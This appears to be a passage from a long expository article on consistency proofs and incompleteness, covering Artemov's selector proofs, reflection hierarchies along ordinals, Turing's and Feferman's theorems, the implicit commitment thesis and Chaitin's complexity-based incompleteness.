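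Tarski's theorem does not apply to RGA, because a sentence equivalent to its own untruth can lack a truth value. Ford (2026), in *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic*, defines truth for RGA's whole language within RGA and derives the system's consistency from this definition. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, reports that Ford adds a rule in a later paper to derive consistency as a single universal sentence, and that this rule makes the system stronger.

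Giving up excluded middle makes ordinary reasoning harder. One can't always assume φ, derive ψ and conclude φ → ψ, because φ may have no truth value. For some formulas A, RGA proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, but "for every x, A(x)" is neither true nor false. A universal sentence in RGA therefore means something different from the same sentence in PA. Ford's machine-checked proofs rely on Isabelle/HOL, which uses classical logic and is much stronger than PA.

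### Artemov's selector proofs

Sergei Artemov keeps PA, its logic and its standard provability predicate, but replaces the sentence Con(PA). Let C(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". Con(PA) is the single sentence ∀x C(x). Artemov has argued since *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) that the infinite series C(0), C(1), C(2), ... represents the consistency of PA better than Con(PA) does.

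PA proves each C(n) by calculation, but Artemov requires more than that. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, defines a selector proof of the series as a pair. The selector is a computable function s that takes n and outputs a proof of C(n). The verifier is a proof in PA that the selector always succeeds, that is, a proof of

∀x Proof(s(x), ⌜C(ẋ)⌝).

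Artemov requires s to be primitive recursive, which means roughly that a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts.

Artemov argues that mathematicians already accept proofs of this kind. Textbooks say that PA proves complete induction, the principle that a property holds of every number if it holds of each number whenever it holds of all smaller ones. No single sentence of PA covers all properties, so the textbooks give a recipe that turns any formula into a proof of complete induction for that formula. Artemov also finds this format in Hilbert's plan for consistency proofs, which was to transform any derivation into a form that clearly contains no contradiction.

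Artemov's selector adapts the argument for Mostowski's theorem that PA proves each of its finite parts consistent. Given a number d that codes a derivation, the selector outputs a proof in PA.

1. It finds a number n that bounds the complexity of every formula in d.
2. It writes down the formula Trₙ, which defines truth for sentences up to that complexity.
3. It proves that the axioms used in d are true according to Trₙ and that the rules of inference preserve this, so every line of d is true.
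4. It proves that 0 = 1 is not true according to Trₙ, so d is not a proof of 0 = 1.

No single formula defines truth for all of PA, but each derivation needs only one of the formulas Trₙ. The verifier is PA's proof that the recipe always outputs a correct proof.

Grobner extends the method to ZF. His selector lists the finitely many axioms in d and uses ZF's proof that they are consistent to show that d does not prove 0 = 1. This works for any system that can prove each of its finite parts consistent by a uniform procedure, but not for the set theory NBG, which cannot prove all of its finite parts consistent.

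### From the selector to Con(PA)

The verifier's proof shows that every C(n) has a proof in PA. To conclude that every C(n) is true, PA would need the uniform reflection principle for the formula C, which implies Con(PA). The gap can also be seen using models, which are structures in which all the axioms hold. PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, so it has a model. This model contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, each of which satisfies C. It also contains larger, "nonstandard" elements, one of which counts in the model as the code of a proof of 0 = 1. The verifier's theorem holds in this model too, but the selector's output for that element is nonstandard and is not a real proof.

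Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, determined how much the verifier's theorem contains. Let F(x) be a formula that a program can check for each x. PA proves that the following two statements are equivalent:

- for every x, PA proves F(x)
- if PA is consistent, then F(x) holds for every x

The first statement implies the second because a consistent system with basic arithmetic proves no false sentence of this simple kind. The second also implies the first. For any x, if F(x) is true, PA proves it by calculation. If F(x) is false, then by the second statement PA is inconsistent, so it proves every sentence, including F(x).

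When F is C, the second statement becomes Con(PA) → Con(PA), which would hold with any sentence in place of Con(PA). Without the particular function s, what PA proves about the selector is therefore equivalent to a trivial statement.

The argument also gives a much simpler selector. Given x, the selector checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If x doesn't, the selector writes out the calculation that confirms this. If x does, the selector extends that proof by a few lines to derive C(x), since anything follows from 0 = 1. PA easily proves that this always works. Grobner shows that this trivial selector exists for any system with a little arithmetic, whether or not the system is consistent, and traces the main idea to a 1986 paper by Pudlák.

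Artemov accepts that this is a selector proof of the series but denies that it proves consistency. If x did code a contradiction, the trivial selector would produce a fake proof that it didn't. He therefore requires a selector to come from a convincing informal argument that each derivation is free of contradiction, as his own selector does. One objection is that this requirement relies on an informal judgment. Artemov replies that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem does too, because someone has to decide that Con(PA) expresses consistency and Rosser's sentence does not.

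That reply is fair, but it relies almost entirely on the informal requirement. Artemov's construction applies to every system that contains PA, and it never assumes that the system is consistent. Suppose we add 0 = 1 to PA as an axiom. Given a derivation d in this system, the same steps produce a proof in the system that d does not end in 0 = 1. The system proves that the added axiom is true according to Trₙ, and PA proves that 0 = 1 is not true according to Trₙ. PA can verify this selector as well. A selector proof therefore cannot distinguish a consistent system from an inconsistent one unless we already accept the axioms.

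For someone who does accept them, the construction shows how far PA can carry out the obvious argument for its own consistency. That argument is that PA's axioms are true, its rules preserve truth and 0 = 1 is false. PA cannot express the argument because it has no truth predicate for its whole language. Artemov shows that PA can carry it out for any one derivation, and can prove that this is possible for every derivation.

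### Which consistency proofs Gödel's theorem forbids

PA proves some universal statements and has only selector proofs of others. A selector proof of the series F(0), F(1), F(2), … is compact if, for some finite part W of PA, PA proves that every output of the selector is a proof in W. By a lemma of Gadsby's, PA has a compact selector proof of the series if and only if it proves ∀x F(x).

If PA proves ∀x F(x), that proof uses finitely many axioms, and one more step gives F(n) for any n. Conversely, suppose PA proves that, for every x, the selector outputs a proof of F(x) in W, a finite part of PA. PA proves uniform reflection for each of its finite parts, so it also proves ∀x F(x).

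PA does not prove Con(PA), so it has no compact selector proof of its consistency. *Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov, 2025) presents this as the answer to Lev Beklemishev's question about which consistency proofs Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Artemov's own proof is not compact, because derivations with more complex formulas need more complex truth definitions, which need more of PA's induction axioms.

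But each C(n) also has a proof by calculation that uses no induction. Because PA is consistent, every proof that the trivial selector actually outputs can be of this kind. The trivial selector still isn't compact, because PA cannot rule out that x codes a contradiction. Whether a selector proof is compact therefore depends on what PA can prove about the selector's outputs, not only on which axioms those outputs use.

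PA can prove the consistency of only some systems in this way. It follows from Gadsby's equivalence that PA has a selector proof of the consistency of a system W exactly when PA proves Con(PA) → Con(W). Selector proofs of consistency are thus relative consistency proofs, which assume that PA is consistent and show that W is too. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently told Artemov in 2019 that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). If it had one, PA would prove that if PA is consistent, so is PA + Con(PA). Then PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency, contrary to the second incompleteness theorem. Gadsby also shows that adding a second selector, for proofs that the first selector works, does not remove this limit.

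Some systems slightly stronger than PA fall within the limit. One is PA with "slow consistency", a weakened form of Con(PA) that PA still cannot prove. Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov used a selector to show that this system is consistent if PA is. Selector proofs can also be far from trivial when no simple check settles the individual cases. For example, PA has a selector proof that every Goodstein sequence, a sequence of numbers that typically grows enormously before it falls to zero, reaches zero. The trivial selector does not work here because running such a sequence to its end can take longer than any primitive recursive function allows.

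### Artemov's larger claims

Artemov rejects the usual view that a system cannot prove its own consistency, partly because he considers Con(PA) the wrong sentence for expressing PA's consistency. In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025), he argues that consistency concerns only real derivations, whose codes are ordinary numbers, whereas the quantifier in Con(PA) also covers the nonstandard elements of other models. PA already proves each sentence in the series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, so adding the series to PA gives no new theorems. Adding Con(PA) does give new theorems, so Con(PA) is strictly stronger than the series.

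On the orthodox view, Con(PA) is a sentence about the ordinary natural numbers and is true of them exactly when PA is consistent. Nonstandard models help explain why PA does not prove Con(PA), but they do not change what it means. If they did, Goldbach's conjecture as written in PA would not be about the ordinary even numbers either.

PA also proves every member of the series, but as Grobner points out, it would do so even if it were inconsistent. The informative claim is that every member is true. Artemov formalizes that claim using a truth predicate for simple sentences, and his own argument shows that PA proves the formalized claim equivalent to Con(PA). The series is weaker than Con(PA) only when treated as a list of axioms, and such a list doesn't include the claim that all of its axioms are true.

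Others who have worked on selector proofs draw more modest conclusions. Gadsby, a doctoral student at Artemov's university, leaves the philosophical question open and treats selectors as a technical tool. Grobner, who discussed his paper with Artemov, thinks selectors reveal a real intermediate level between proving each case separately and proving Con(T). But he writes that they do not challenge Gödel's theorem or give a general way to pass from provability to truth.

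Artemov claims that his result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI, and undercuts the Lucas–Penrose argument that human minds surpass machines. He says PA can certify its own Π1 theorems. If PA proved ∀x F(x) while F(n) was false for some n, there would be a derivation k of 0 = 1 in PA. Artemov's selector produces a proof that k is not such a derivation, so he concludes that F(n) must be true.

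However, the selector's output for k is another proof in PA, and it would exist even if k ended in 0 = 1. Relying on it means assuming that PA's proofs are trustworthy, which was the point in question. Anyone who had k could check its steps and read its last line. Self-verification is hard when a system must rely on proofs that are not yet available to check. This requires the general principle "if φ is provable, then φ". Selector proofs do not supply that principle, and Löb's theorem rules it out for every sentence φ that the system does not already prove.

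## Extending a system with statements of its own soundness

PA cannot prove Con(PA), but someone who believes that PA is sound can add Con(PA) as an axiom. The enlarged system cannot prove its own consistency either, so one can add that too, and continue:

T₀ = PA, T₁ = T₀ + Con(T₀), T₂ = T₁ + Con(T₁), …

If Tₙ is consistent, Tₙ₊₁ proves something that Tₙ does not, because Con(Tₙ) is an axiom of Tₙ₊₁ but not a theorem of Tₙ.

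Adding Con(T) to a consistent system T can produce an inconsistent one. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, so adding its consistency sentence produces a contradiction. If T is Σ1-sound, however, Con(T) is a true Π1 sentence, and adding a true Π1 sentence π keeps the system Σ1-sound. If T + π proves a Σ1 sentence σ, then T proves "σ or not π", which is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence and is therefore true. Since π is true, σ must be true. So if PA is Σ1-sound, every Tₙ is too.

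Let T_ω be the union of all these systems. Any proof in T_ω uses finitely many axioms and so belongs to some Tₙ, so T_ω is also Σ1-sound. T_ω proves Con(T₀), Con(T₁) and so on. But a program can list its axioms, so the second incompleteness theorem applies to it as it does to PA, and it cannot prove Con(T_ω) or the equivalent statement "for every n, Tₙ is consistent". Artemov observes that T_ω does have a selector proof of its own consistency: given a derivation, one finds an n for which it belongs to Tₙ and cites the axiom Con(Tₙ). To get Con(T_ω) itself, one has to add it as an axiom, and then the process starts again.

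### Ordinals and their notations

Ordinals number the stages of such a process. After 0, 1, 2, … comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, and much later ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The first ordinal beyond all the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), … is ε₀. No sequence of ordinals descends forever. An ordering with this property is called a well-ordering, and it allows transfinite induction: if a property holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, it holds of every ordinal, since otherwise there would be a smallest exception.

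Stage α + 1 adds the consistency sentence of stage α, and a limit stage such as ω collects the axioms of all earlier stages. A consistency sentence has to describe the system's axioms in arithmetic, which has no names for infinite ordinals, so one uses a notation, a number that codes the ordinal. A notation for ω codes a program that outputs notations for an increasing sequence of finite numbers. All correct notations for ω give T_ω the same theorems. The theorems can differ at stage ω + 1, because Con(T_ω) depends on how one describes T_ω, and PA may not prove that two descriptions fit the same system.

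### Turing's completeness theorem

Turing studied these sequences in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). He hoped to confine the non-mechanical part of mathematics to judging whether a given notation stands for an ordinal. He proved that for every true Π1 sentence π, there is a notation for ω + 1 whose corresponding system proves π.

The trick can be stated in terms of consistency sentences. Let π be the statement "every n passes test A", for example Goldbach's conjecture, and let U be a system described by a program that lists its axioms.

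1. The program lists the axioms of PA.
2. It tests n = 0, 1, 2, … in turn, and adds Con(Tₙ) each time n passes.
3. If some n fails, it adds Con(U) and stops testing.

The diagonal lemma lets the description refer to itself in this way. If π is true, the third step never happens, so U is T_ω with an unusual description of its axioms, and U + Con(U) is a version of stage ω + 1. PA proves that if π is false, Con(U) is an axiom of U. PA also proves the second incompleteness theorem for U, so it proves that U would then be inconsistent. PA therefore proves Con(U) → π, and U + Con(U) proves π.

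The same steps prove π in U + Con(U) even if π is false, in which case U + Con(U) is inconsistent. To trust the proof, we have to know that U is T_ω, which amounts to knowing π. The axioms Con(T₀), Con(T₁) and so on play no part in the argument, as Walsh (2021) points out in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*. Turing wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value", because anyone who accepted the notation would already be assuming the result.

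Turing had also considered ranking theorems by depth, according to the first stage that proves them. The completeness theorem rules out the simple version of this idea, since every true Π1 sentence is provable by stage ω + 1 under some notation, including the consistency sentences of much later stages. Fixing the notations in advance for all ordinals up to some large one avoids this problem. But then, as Turing noted, a single system contains all the stages, so some true sentences are never proved.

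### Feferman's theorem

Adding consistency sentences to PA cannot prove all the truths of arithmetic, even with well-chosen notations. Each consistency sentence is a true Π1 sentence, so everything they prove follows from PA together with all true Π1 sentences. The same limit applies to local reflection, the statements □φ → φ. If the system proves φ, then □φ → φ follows from φ. If it doesn't, then ¬□φ is a true Π1 sentence, which implies □φ → φ.

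The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* explains why PA and the true Π1 sentences together do not prove every true Π2 sentence, where a Π2 sentence has the form "for every n there is an m such that…". Provability from PA and the true Π1 sentences can be expressed by a formula of the opposite form, "there is an n such that for every m…". If every true Π2 sentence were provable from them, that formula would define truth for Π2 sentences. The argument for Tarski's theorem rules this out, because the formula's negation is Π2.

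Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that uniform reflection does suffice. For every true arithmetical sentence φ, there is a notation along which repeatedly adding uniform reflection to PA eventually proves φ. His proof is notoriously intricate. In *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024), Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger give a short proof that encodes the truth of φ in an ordering.

An example by Georg Kreisel, which Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2024) present in *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings*, encodes the truth of a Π1 sentence in an ordering. Kreisel puts the natural numbers in their usual order but reverses the order of all numbers above the sentence's first counterexample, if there is one. A program can compare any two numbers in this ordering by checking finitely many cases. If the sentence is true, the ordering is 0, 1, 2, …, which is a well-ordering, but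 if it is false, the numbers above the counterexample form an infinite descending sequence. Induction along this ordering therefore proves the sentence.

Pakhomov and colleagues treat an arbitrary arithmetical sentence φ in three steps.

1. If φ is false, some function supplies an example for every "there is" in the negation of φ. They arrange the finite attempts to write down such a function in an ordering L, which has an infinite descent exactly when one of the attempts can continue forever. So L is a well-ordering if and only if φ is true.
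2. A modest extension of PA that can also speak of sets of numbers proves this equivalence. It follows that PA with transfinite induction along L proves φ.
3. Uniform reflection, repeated along L and once more, proves transfinite induction along L. The proof of this step uses Löb's theorem.

They also determine how long the orderings must be. For a true sentence with 2n + 1 alternating quantifiers, beginning with "for every", an ordering of type ωⁿ + 1 is enough. For some true sentences with 2n alternating quantifiers, no ordering of type ωⁿ or shorter is enough.

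### Why this gives no mechanical route to the truth

No program can list correct notations that together suffice for every arithmetical truth. If one could, we could list all the truths of arithmetic by searching for proofs at each of those stages, contrary to Gödel's first theorem. Feferman found single paths through the notations along which uniform reflection proves every arithmetical truth, but Walsh notes that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths themselves.

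Allowing only simple orderings has not excluded the tricks. Kreisel's example still works with orderings that a program can compute in little more than linear time. Beklemishev and Pakhomov tried orderings that finite automata can recognise and concluded that this does not solve the problem either. Logicians agree on many examples of natural notations, but nobody has found a general definition.

When a natural ordinal notation is fixed in advance, the number of repetitions does indicate how strong the resulting system is. Adding consistency sentences to a weak fragment of PA at every stage below ε₀ yields a system that proves exactly the same Π1 sentences as PA. Matching the Π1 theorems of PA + Con(PA) takes all the stages below ε₀·2.

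### Gentzen's proof and a single step of reflection

The natural notation for ε₀ represents each nonzero ordinal below it as a finite sum of powers of ω, such as ω^(ω+1) + ω² + ω². The exponents never increase from left to right, and each is smaller than the ordinal itself, so writing the exponents in the same way gives a finite expression. A program can easily compare two such expressions.

Gentzen used these ordinals in 1936 to prove that PA is consistent. He assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to each derivation and showed how to turn any derivation of a contradiction into one with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible if ε₀ is well-ordered. Apart from this assumption, the proof uses only elementary reasoning about finite expressions. It needs induction up to ε₀ only for properties that a program can check, whereas PA has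 ordinary induction for properties of any complexity. So the proof doesn't simply assume PA's consistency, although a sceptic about PA may also doubt that ε₀ is well-ordered.

PA proves transfinite induction up to each of the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, but by the second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove induction up to ε₀. Adding uniform reflection makes this provable, as Nicolai and Piazza explain in *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (2019). PA can prove that, for every n, it proves induction up to the nth tower. Uniform reflection then gives induction up to every tower, and therefore up to ε₀. The converse also holds, though it is harder to prove, so adding uniform reflection to PA gives the same theorems as adding induction up to ε₀ for all arithmetical formulas. These theorems include Con(PA) and the statement that every Goodstein sequence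 reaches zero.

### Does accepting a system commit one to its soundness?

In *Reflecting on incompleteness*, Feferman described reflection principles as a way to generate larger systems "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". Philosophers call this the implicit commitment thesis. The thesis is attractive because it seems odd to accept the axioms of PA while doubting whether PA is consistent.

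Walter Dean objects that a person's reasons for accepting a system may support that system and nothing stronger. He calls such a system epistemically stable and gives two examples. According to William Tait, the finitist, who accepts only finite constructions, can justify exactly the theorems of primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). But uniform reflection even for a system weaker than PRA implies all of PA's induction axioms, which the finitist has no reason to accept. Daniel Isaacson holds that PA captures what one can see directly from understanding the natural numbers, and that seeing the truth of PA's Gödel sentence also requires the concept of provability, which goes beyond that understanding.

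Nicolai and Piazza accept that these positions carry no commitment to new arithmetical theorems. They argue that anyone who accepts a system is still committed to a "semantic core", which includes the claim that its axioms are true. One can formulate this core with a new truth predicate so that it proves no new sentences of arithmetic. Whether someone is also committed to reflection then depends on why they accept the system. Nicolai and Piazza thus answer Dean's objection but give up the claim that acceptance by itself leads to stronger arithmetic.

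*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) defends the stronger claim for local reflection. Suppose the axioms of T are given in a form you understand, and you have no mathematical grounds to doubt them. To have grounds for doubting □φ → φ, you would need a plausible situation in which T proves φ but φ is false. Some axiom of T would then be false too, and you have no grounds to think that possible. Brauer replies to Dean that Tait's finitist accepts each axiom of PRA but cannot grasp the system as a whole, because that requires a general concept of function. He concedes that a creature could accept PA without having the concept of proof, and restricts the thesis to reasoners who have that concept.

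Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, derive a commitment to uniform reflection from two assumptions. The first is that if a weak system can verify a simple translation of all proofs in a system S into proofs in a system U, then accepting U carries every commitment of S. The second is that if a weak system can prove that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all axioms, then anyone who accepts the axioms is committed to "for every x, A(x)". T proves each particular statement "if k codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)". Adding all of these to T as axioms gives no new theorems, so by the first assumption it gives no new commitments. The second assumption then commits anyone who accepts T to the general statement for all k and n, which is uniform reflection for φ.

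Both assumptions are needed for this, so a critic only has to reject one. The first is more doubtful, because a person might have good reason to accept one list of axioms but no reason to accept another list that yields the same theorems. For this reason, Brauer ties commitment to a particular description of the axioms.

Accounts differ on what kind of support the new axiom has. Horsten (2021) argues in *On Reflection* that reflecting on an accepted theory can warrant belief in its consistency without justifying that belief. On one account of such warrant, people engaged in mathematical inquiry are entitled to presuppose that their theories are consistent. This entitlement covers many theories but is weaker than evidence. Brauer's argument offers full justification, but only for theories beyond mathematical doubt. Extending it to ordinary justified belief would imply that nobody can be justified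 in believing an inconsistent theory. That seems too strong, since Gottlob Frege had apparently good reasons for the axioms that Bertrand Russell showed to be inconsistent in 1902.

The reason for adding Con(T) is therefore the reason for believing T's axioms, together with the recognition that Con(T) expresses T's consistency. Adding it does not make T more credible, nor does the risk of unsoundness grow with each step. If PA is sound, every stage with a correct notation is sound, so someone who is 99% confident in PA can be at least 99% confident in all of those stages together. From stage ω + 1 on, a reasoner also needs grounds for thinking the notation is correct. For the standard notation of ε₀, these come from understanding how the ordinals below it are built. For the notations in Turing's proof, they would have to include a proof of the very sentence in question.

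## Proving that an output is complex

Con(T) is one true sentence that a consistent system T cannot prove. In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin found infinitely many others, each stating that a particular string of bits has no short description.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (Chaitin, 1974) gives the example of 000101 repeated a million times, which is 6,000,000 bits long but can be printed by a very short program. K(x) depends on the programming language, but its values in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, because a fixed interpreter lets programs in one language run in the other.

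A string's complexity can't be much greater than its length, since a program can contain the string and print it. For most strings, it isn't much less than the length either. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program prints at most one string. So the share of n-bit strings with complexity below n − c is less than 2^−c. With c = 10, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

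Upper bounds on complexity are easy to prove. To show that K(x) ≤ L, one runs a program of at most L bits until it prints x. "K(x) ≤ L" is a Σ1 sentence, so T proves it whenever it is true. The lower bound "K(x) > L" is a Π1 sentence, because it means that no program of at most L bits ever prints x. Running these programs rules out the ones that halt with a different output, but some of the others may run forever without T being able to prove that they do.

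### Chaitin's theorem

Chaitin proved that for every consistent system T with basic arithmetic, there is a number L such that T does not prove "K(x) > L" for any string x.

1. It goes through all texts in order of length and checks whether each one is a proof in T.
2. It stops at the first proof of a sentence of the form "K(x) > L", for any x.
3. It prints that x and halts.

Suppose that everything in this program except the number L takes 10,000 bits, and let L be 10,100. L has 14 binary digits, which take about 28 bits if one writes each digit twice to mark where the number ends, so the whole program is about 10,028 bits long. If it ever found a proof of "K(x) > 10,100", it would print x, so K(x) would be at most 10,028 and T would have proved a false Π1 sentence. A consistent system with basic arithmetic cannot do that, so the program runs forever and T proves no sentence of this form.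 The argument works because L can be much larger than the number of bits needed to write it down.

Suppose the string x records the results of 20,000 coin tosses. Fewer than 2^10,101 programs have at most 10,100 bits, so the probability that one of them prints x is below 2^−9,899. The sentence "K(x) > 10,100" is almost certainly true, but T cannot prove it. The 10,000-bit figure is only illustrative. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives 100,000 as a rough upper estimate of the constant for most natural choices of system and programming language, so 25 kilobytes of random data would be more than enough.

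The proof adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words". That phrase has ten words and seems to define the integer. Chaitin replaced definability with provable complexity, and the contradiction disappears because the search for a proof of high complexity never finds one.

Chaitin later wrote a program of this kind in a version of LISP, described in *Elegant Lisp Programs*. He calls a LISP expression elegant if no smaller expression has the same value. His program consists of a formal system, written as a LISP expression that outputs theorems, and 410 more characters. It computes its own size by adding 410 to the formal system's, searches for a theorem that some expression larger than the program is elegant, and returns the value of that expression. If it succeeded, it would have the same value as a larger elegant expression, which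 is impossible. So a system of N characters cannot prove that any expression of more than N + 410 characters is elegant.

Strings can have complexity above the constant L, as nLab points out. T can even prove, by the counting argument, that some string of 20,000 bits has complexity above 10,100, but it can't prove this of any particular string. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) shows that a program can compute a suitable L from a description of T, but that no program can compute, for every such T, a string x for which "K(x) > L" is true and unprovable. Gödel's construction gives an explicit unprovable sentence for each system, whereas getting one from Chaitin's theorem requires tossing coins to choose x and accepting a tiny risk of error.

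### Ten pounds of axioms

The search program contains a description of T, but the rest of it is the same for every system. A system with n bits of axioms therefore never proves that K(x) > n + c, where c does not depend on the axioms. Chaitin also showed that about n bits of axioms are enough to determine all complexities up to n. A single axiom can give the number h of programs of at most n bits that halt. Knowing h, one runs all these programs in parallel until h of them have halted. The others never halt, so the outputs determine every complexity up to n, and all remaining strings have complexity above n.

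Chaitin took such results to mean that axioms contain a limited amount of information and that theorems cannot contain much more, an idea that became known as Chaitin's heuristic principle. *Gödel's Theorem and Information* (Chaitin, 1982) compares this to being unable to derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms.

Chaitin's favourite example is the number Ω, the probability that a program halts if one chooses its bits by tossing a coin. In a language where no program is the beginning of another, each halting program of k bits contributes 2^−k to Ω. One can use the first N binary digits of Ω to determine which programs of up to N bits halt. To do this, one runs all programs in parallel until the total contribution of those that have halted reaches the number given by these digits. Any program of at most N bits that is still running will never halt, because its contribution would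 push the total above Ω. It takes about N bits of axioms to prove what the first N digits are. In *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics*, Chaitin concludes that mathematics has infinite complexity, while any system of axioms has finite complexity.

Taken literally, the heuristic principle is false. PA proves n + 1 = 1 + n for every particular n. Only finitely many strings have complexity below any given bound, so all but finitely many of these theorems are more complex than a program that lists PA's axioms. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, attributes the mistake to confusing the complexity of a sentence as a piece of text with the complexity that the sentence ascribes to something. Chaitin's theorem limits only how complex T can prove a particular string to be. By 1992 Chaitin was claiming only that one cannot know that a theorem is much more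 complex than the axioms it is derived from.

### What determines the constant

Raatikainen also denies that the smallest possible L for a system, which he calls its characteristic constant, measures the system's strength. He defines an output's complexity as the position of the first program that prints it in a numbered list, and shows that the constant depends on the numbering. For any sound system T, one can choose a numbering in which program 0 searches for a proof in T that some output has complexity above 0, and prints that output. If the search succeeded, the output would have complexity 0 and T would have proved a false sentence, so a sound T contains no such proof. If T is ZFC, the constant is 0 for ZFC and for every weaker system, down to Robinson arithmetic (Q).

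One can also make the constant arbitrarily large by giving the low numbers to programs that obviously do nothing. T can then prove that the number 1 has enormous complexity, even though the program that prints T's axioms is number 1 on the list.

Raatikainen grants that these numberings are bizarre but argues that no numbering is uniquely correct. With an ordinary programming language, Chaitin's bound n + c still holds, but it is only an upper bound on the characteristic constant. No program can compute the constant itself from a description of the system.

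To prove that K(x) > L, T has to prove that no program of at most L bits prints x. Raatikainen therefore identifies the constant with the size of the smallest program that runs forever without T being able to prove it. That is not quite right, because T might still prove that this program would not print x even if it halted. For example, a program might search for a contradiction in T and print 0 if it finds one. T can prove that this program never prints 5.

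One can write a program p that searches for a proof in T of "p does not print x", for any x, and prints the first such x it finds. If T proved any such sentence, p would find a proof of one and print its x, which would make that theorem false and T inconsistent. A consistent T therefore cannot rule out that p prints x, for any x, so it never proves that an x has complexity greater than the length of p. This argument is a version of a second proof of Chaitin's theorem in *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013).

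Strong systems can have smaller constants than weak ones, so the constant does not measure a system's strength. Raatikainen adds to Q finitely many true sentences, each of which states that a certain program never halts. With enough of these sentences, Q has a larger constant than second-order arithmetic, a system in which one can develop nearly all ordinary mathematics. But the enlarged Q still has only finitely many axioms, so if it is consistent, it cannot prove all of PA's induction axioms. The complexity of the axioms does not measure strength either. A long random selection of equations of the form n = n is very complex, but all of them follow from the single axiom "for every x, x = x".

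### A revised principle

Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, tried to save the heuristic principle by subtracting the length |x| of a sentence from its complexity:

δ(x) = K(x) − |x|

The theorems n + 1 = 1 + n then cause no trouble, because they get longer as they get more complex. Calude and Jürgensen claim that for any sound system with enough arithmetic there is a number N such that no theorem has δ above N. They also claim that the proportion of true sentences of length n that are provable tends to zero as n grows.

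*On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (Salehi, 2023) gives a simple counterexample. If a sentence S has very high δ, so does the sentence "if 0 = 1, then S", because its length and complexity differ from those of S by only a few bits. But every system proves this second sentence.

The counterexample requires sentences with arbitrarily high δ. If no sentence of a language has δ above some bound N, the principle holds trivially and doesn't explain why anything is unprovable. The claim about proportions has a similar problem. Its proof relies on true sentences of the form "K(x) > m" that make up at least a fixed share of all texts of length n. Putting "if 0 = 1, then" in front of them gives provable sentences that also make up at least a fixed share of all texts of their length.

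Salehi shows that other measures satisfy the principle, but they are crude. One assigns 0 to a theory whose axioms are all true in some fixed structure and 1 to every other theory. Any measure that satisfies the principle gives its lowest value to sentences that every theory proves and its highest to contradictions, which prove everything. A whole-number measure can therefore take only finitely many values, so nothing like K or δ can satisfy the principle.

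### The surprise examination

Gödel's first theorem leads directly to his second because it supplies a particular sentence that is true if T is consistent. Chaitin's theorem supplies no such sentence, but Kritchman and Raz (2010) derived Gödel's second theorem from it in a different way in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem*.

In the surprise exam paradox, a teacher announces that there will be an exam next week but that the students won't know the day beforehand. The exam can't be on Friday, because the students would know the day by Thursday night. They can then rule out Thursday in the same way, and so on until no day is left.

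Let L be a constant for which Chaitin's theorem holds in T, and let m be the number of integers from 0 to 2^(L+1) whose complexity is above L. There are more integers in this range than programs of at most L bits, so T can prove that m ≥ 1. Suppose that T also proves Con(T).

1. If m = 1, every integer in the range except one has complexity at most L, and T can prove this of each of them by running a program. Since T proves m ≥ 1, it can conclude that the remaining integer has complexity above L. By Chaitin's theorem, T is then inconsistent. So if T is consistent, m ≥ 2.
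2. T can carry out this argument itself. Since it proves Con(T), it proves m ≥ 2.
3. If m = 2, T can prove that all but two of the integers have complexity at most L. Since it proves m ≥ 2, it can conclude that the remaining two have complexity above L. This again contradicts Chaitin's theorem, so T proves m ≥ 3.
4. Continuing in this way, T proves that m is larger than the number of integers in the range, so T is inconsistent.

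Without the assumption that T proves Con(T), the argument stops after one step, at "if T is consistent, then m ≥ 2". The system T + Con(T) proves m ≥ 2, but proving m ≥ 3 in the same way requires the consistency of T + Con(T) and an L large enough for that system too. Each further step requires one more consistency statement.

Kritchman and Raz suggest that the paradox has the same flaw. On their reading, students know that the exam is tomorrow if they can prove that it is and cannot prove that it is on any other day. To exclude Friday, the students must assume that their premises, including the announcement, are consistent. They may believe this, but they cannot prove it from those premises, so they cannot exclude Thursday.

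The mathematician Edward Nelson tried to use the argument to show that PA is inconsistent. He announced a proof in 2011 but withdrew it after Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk independently found an error. His unfinished *Elements* (Nelson, 2015) sets out a revised plan that applies Kritchman and Raz's argument in a much weaker system. Sam Buss and Tao explain in an afterword that the first step works, but the later ones seem to require the weak system's consistency, which the system does not prove.

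### Complexity statements as axioms

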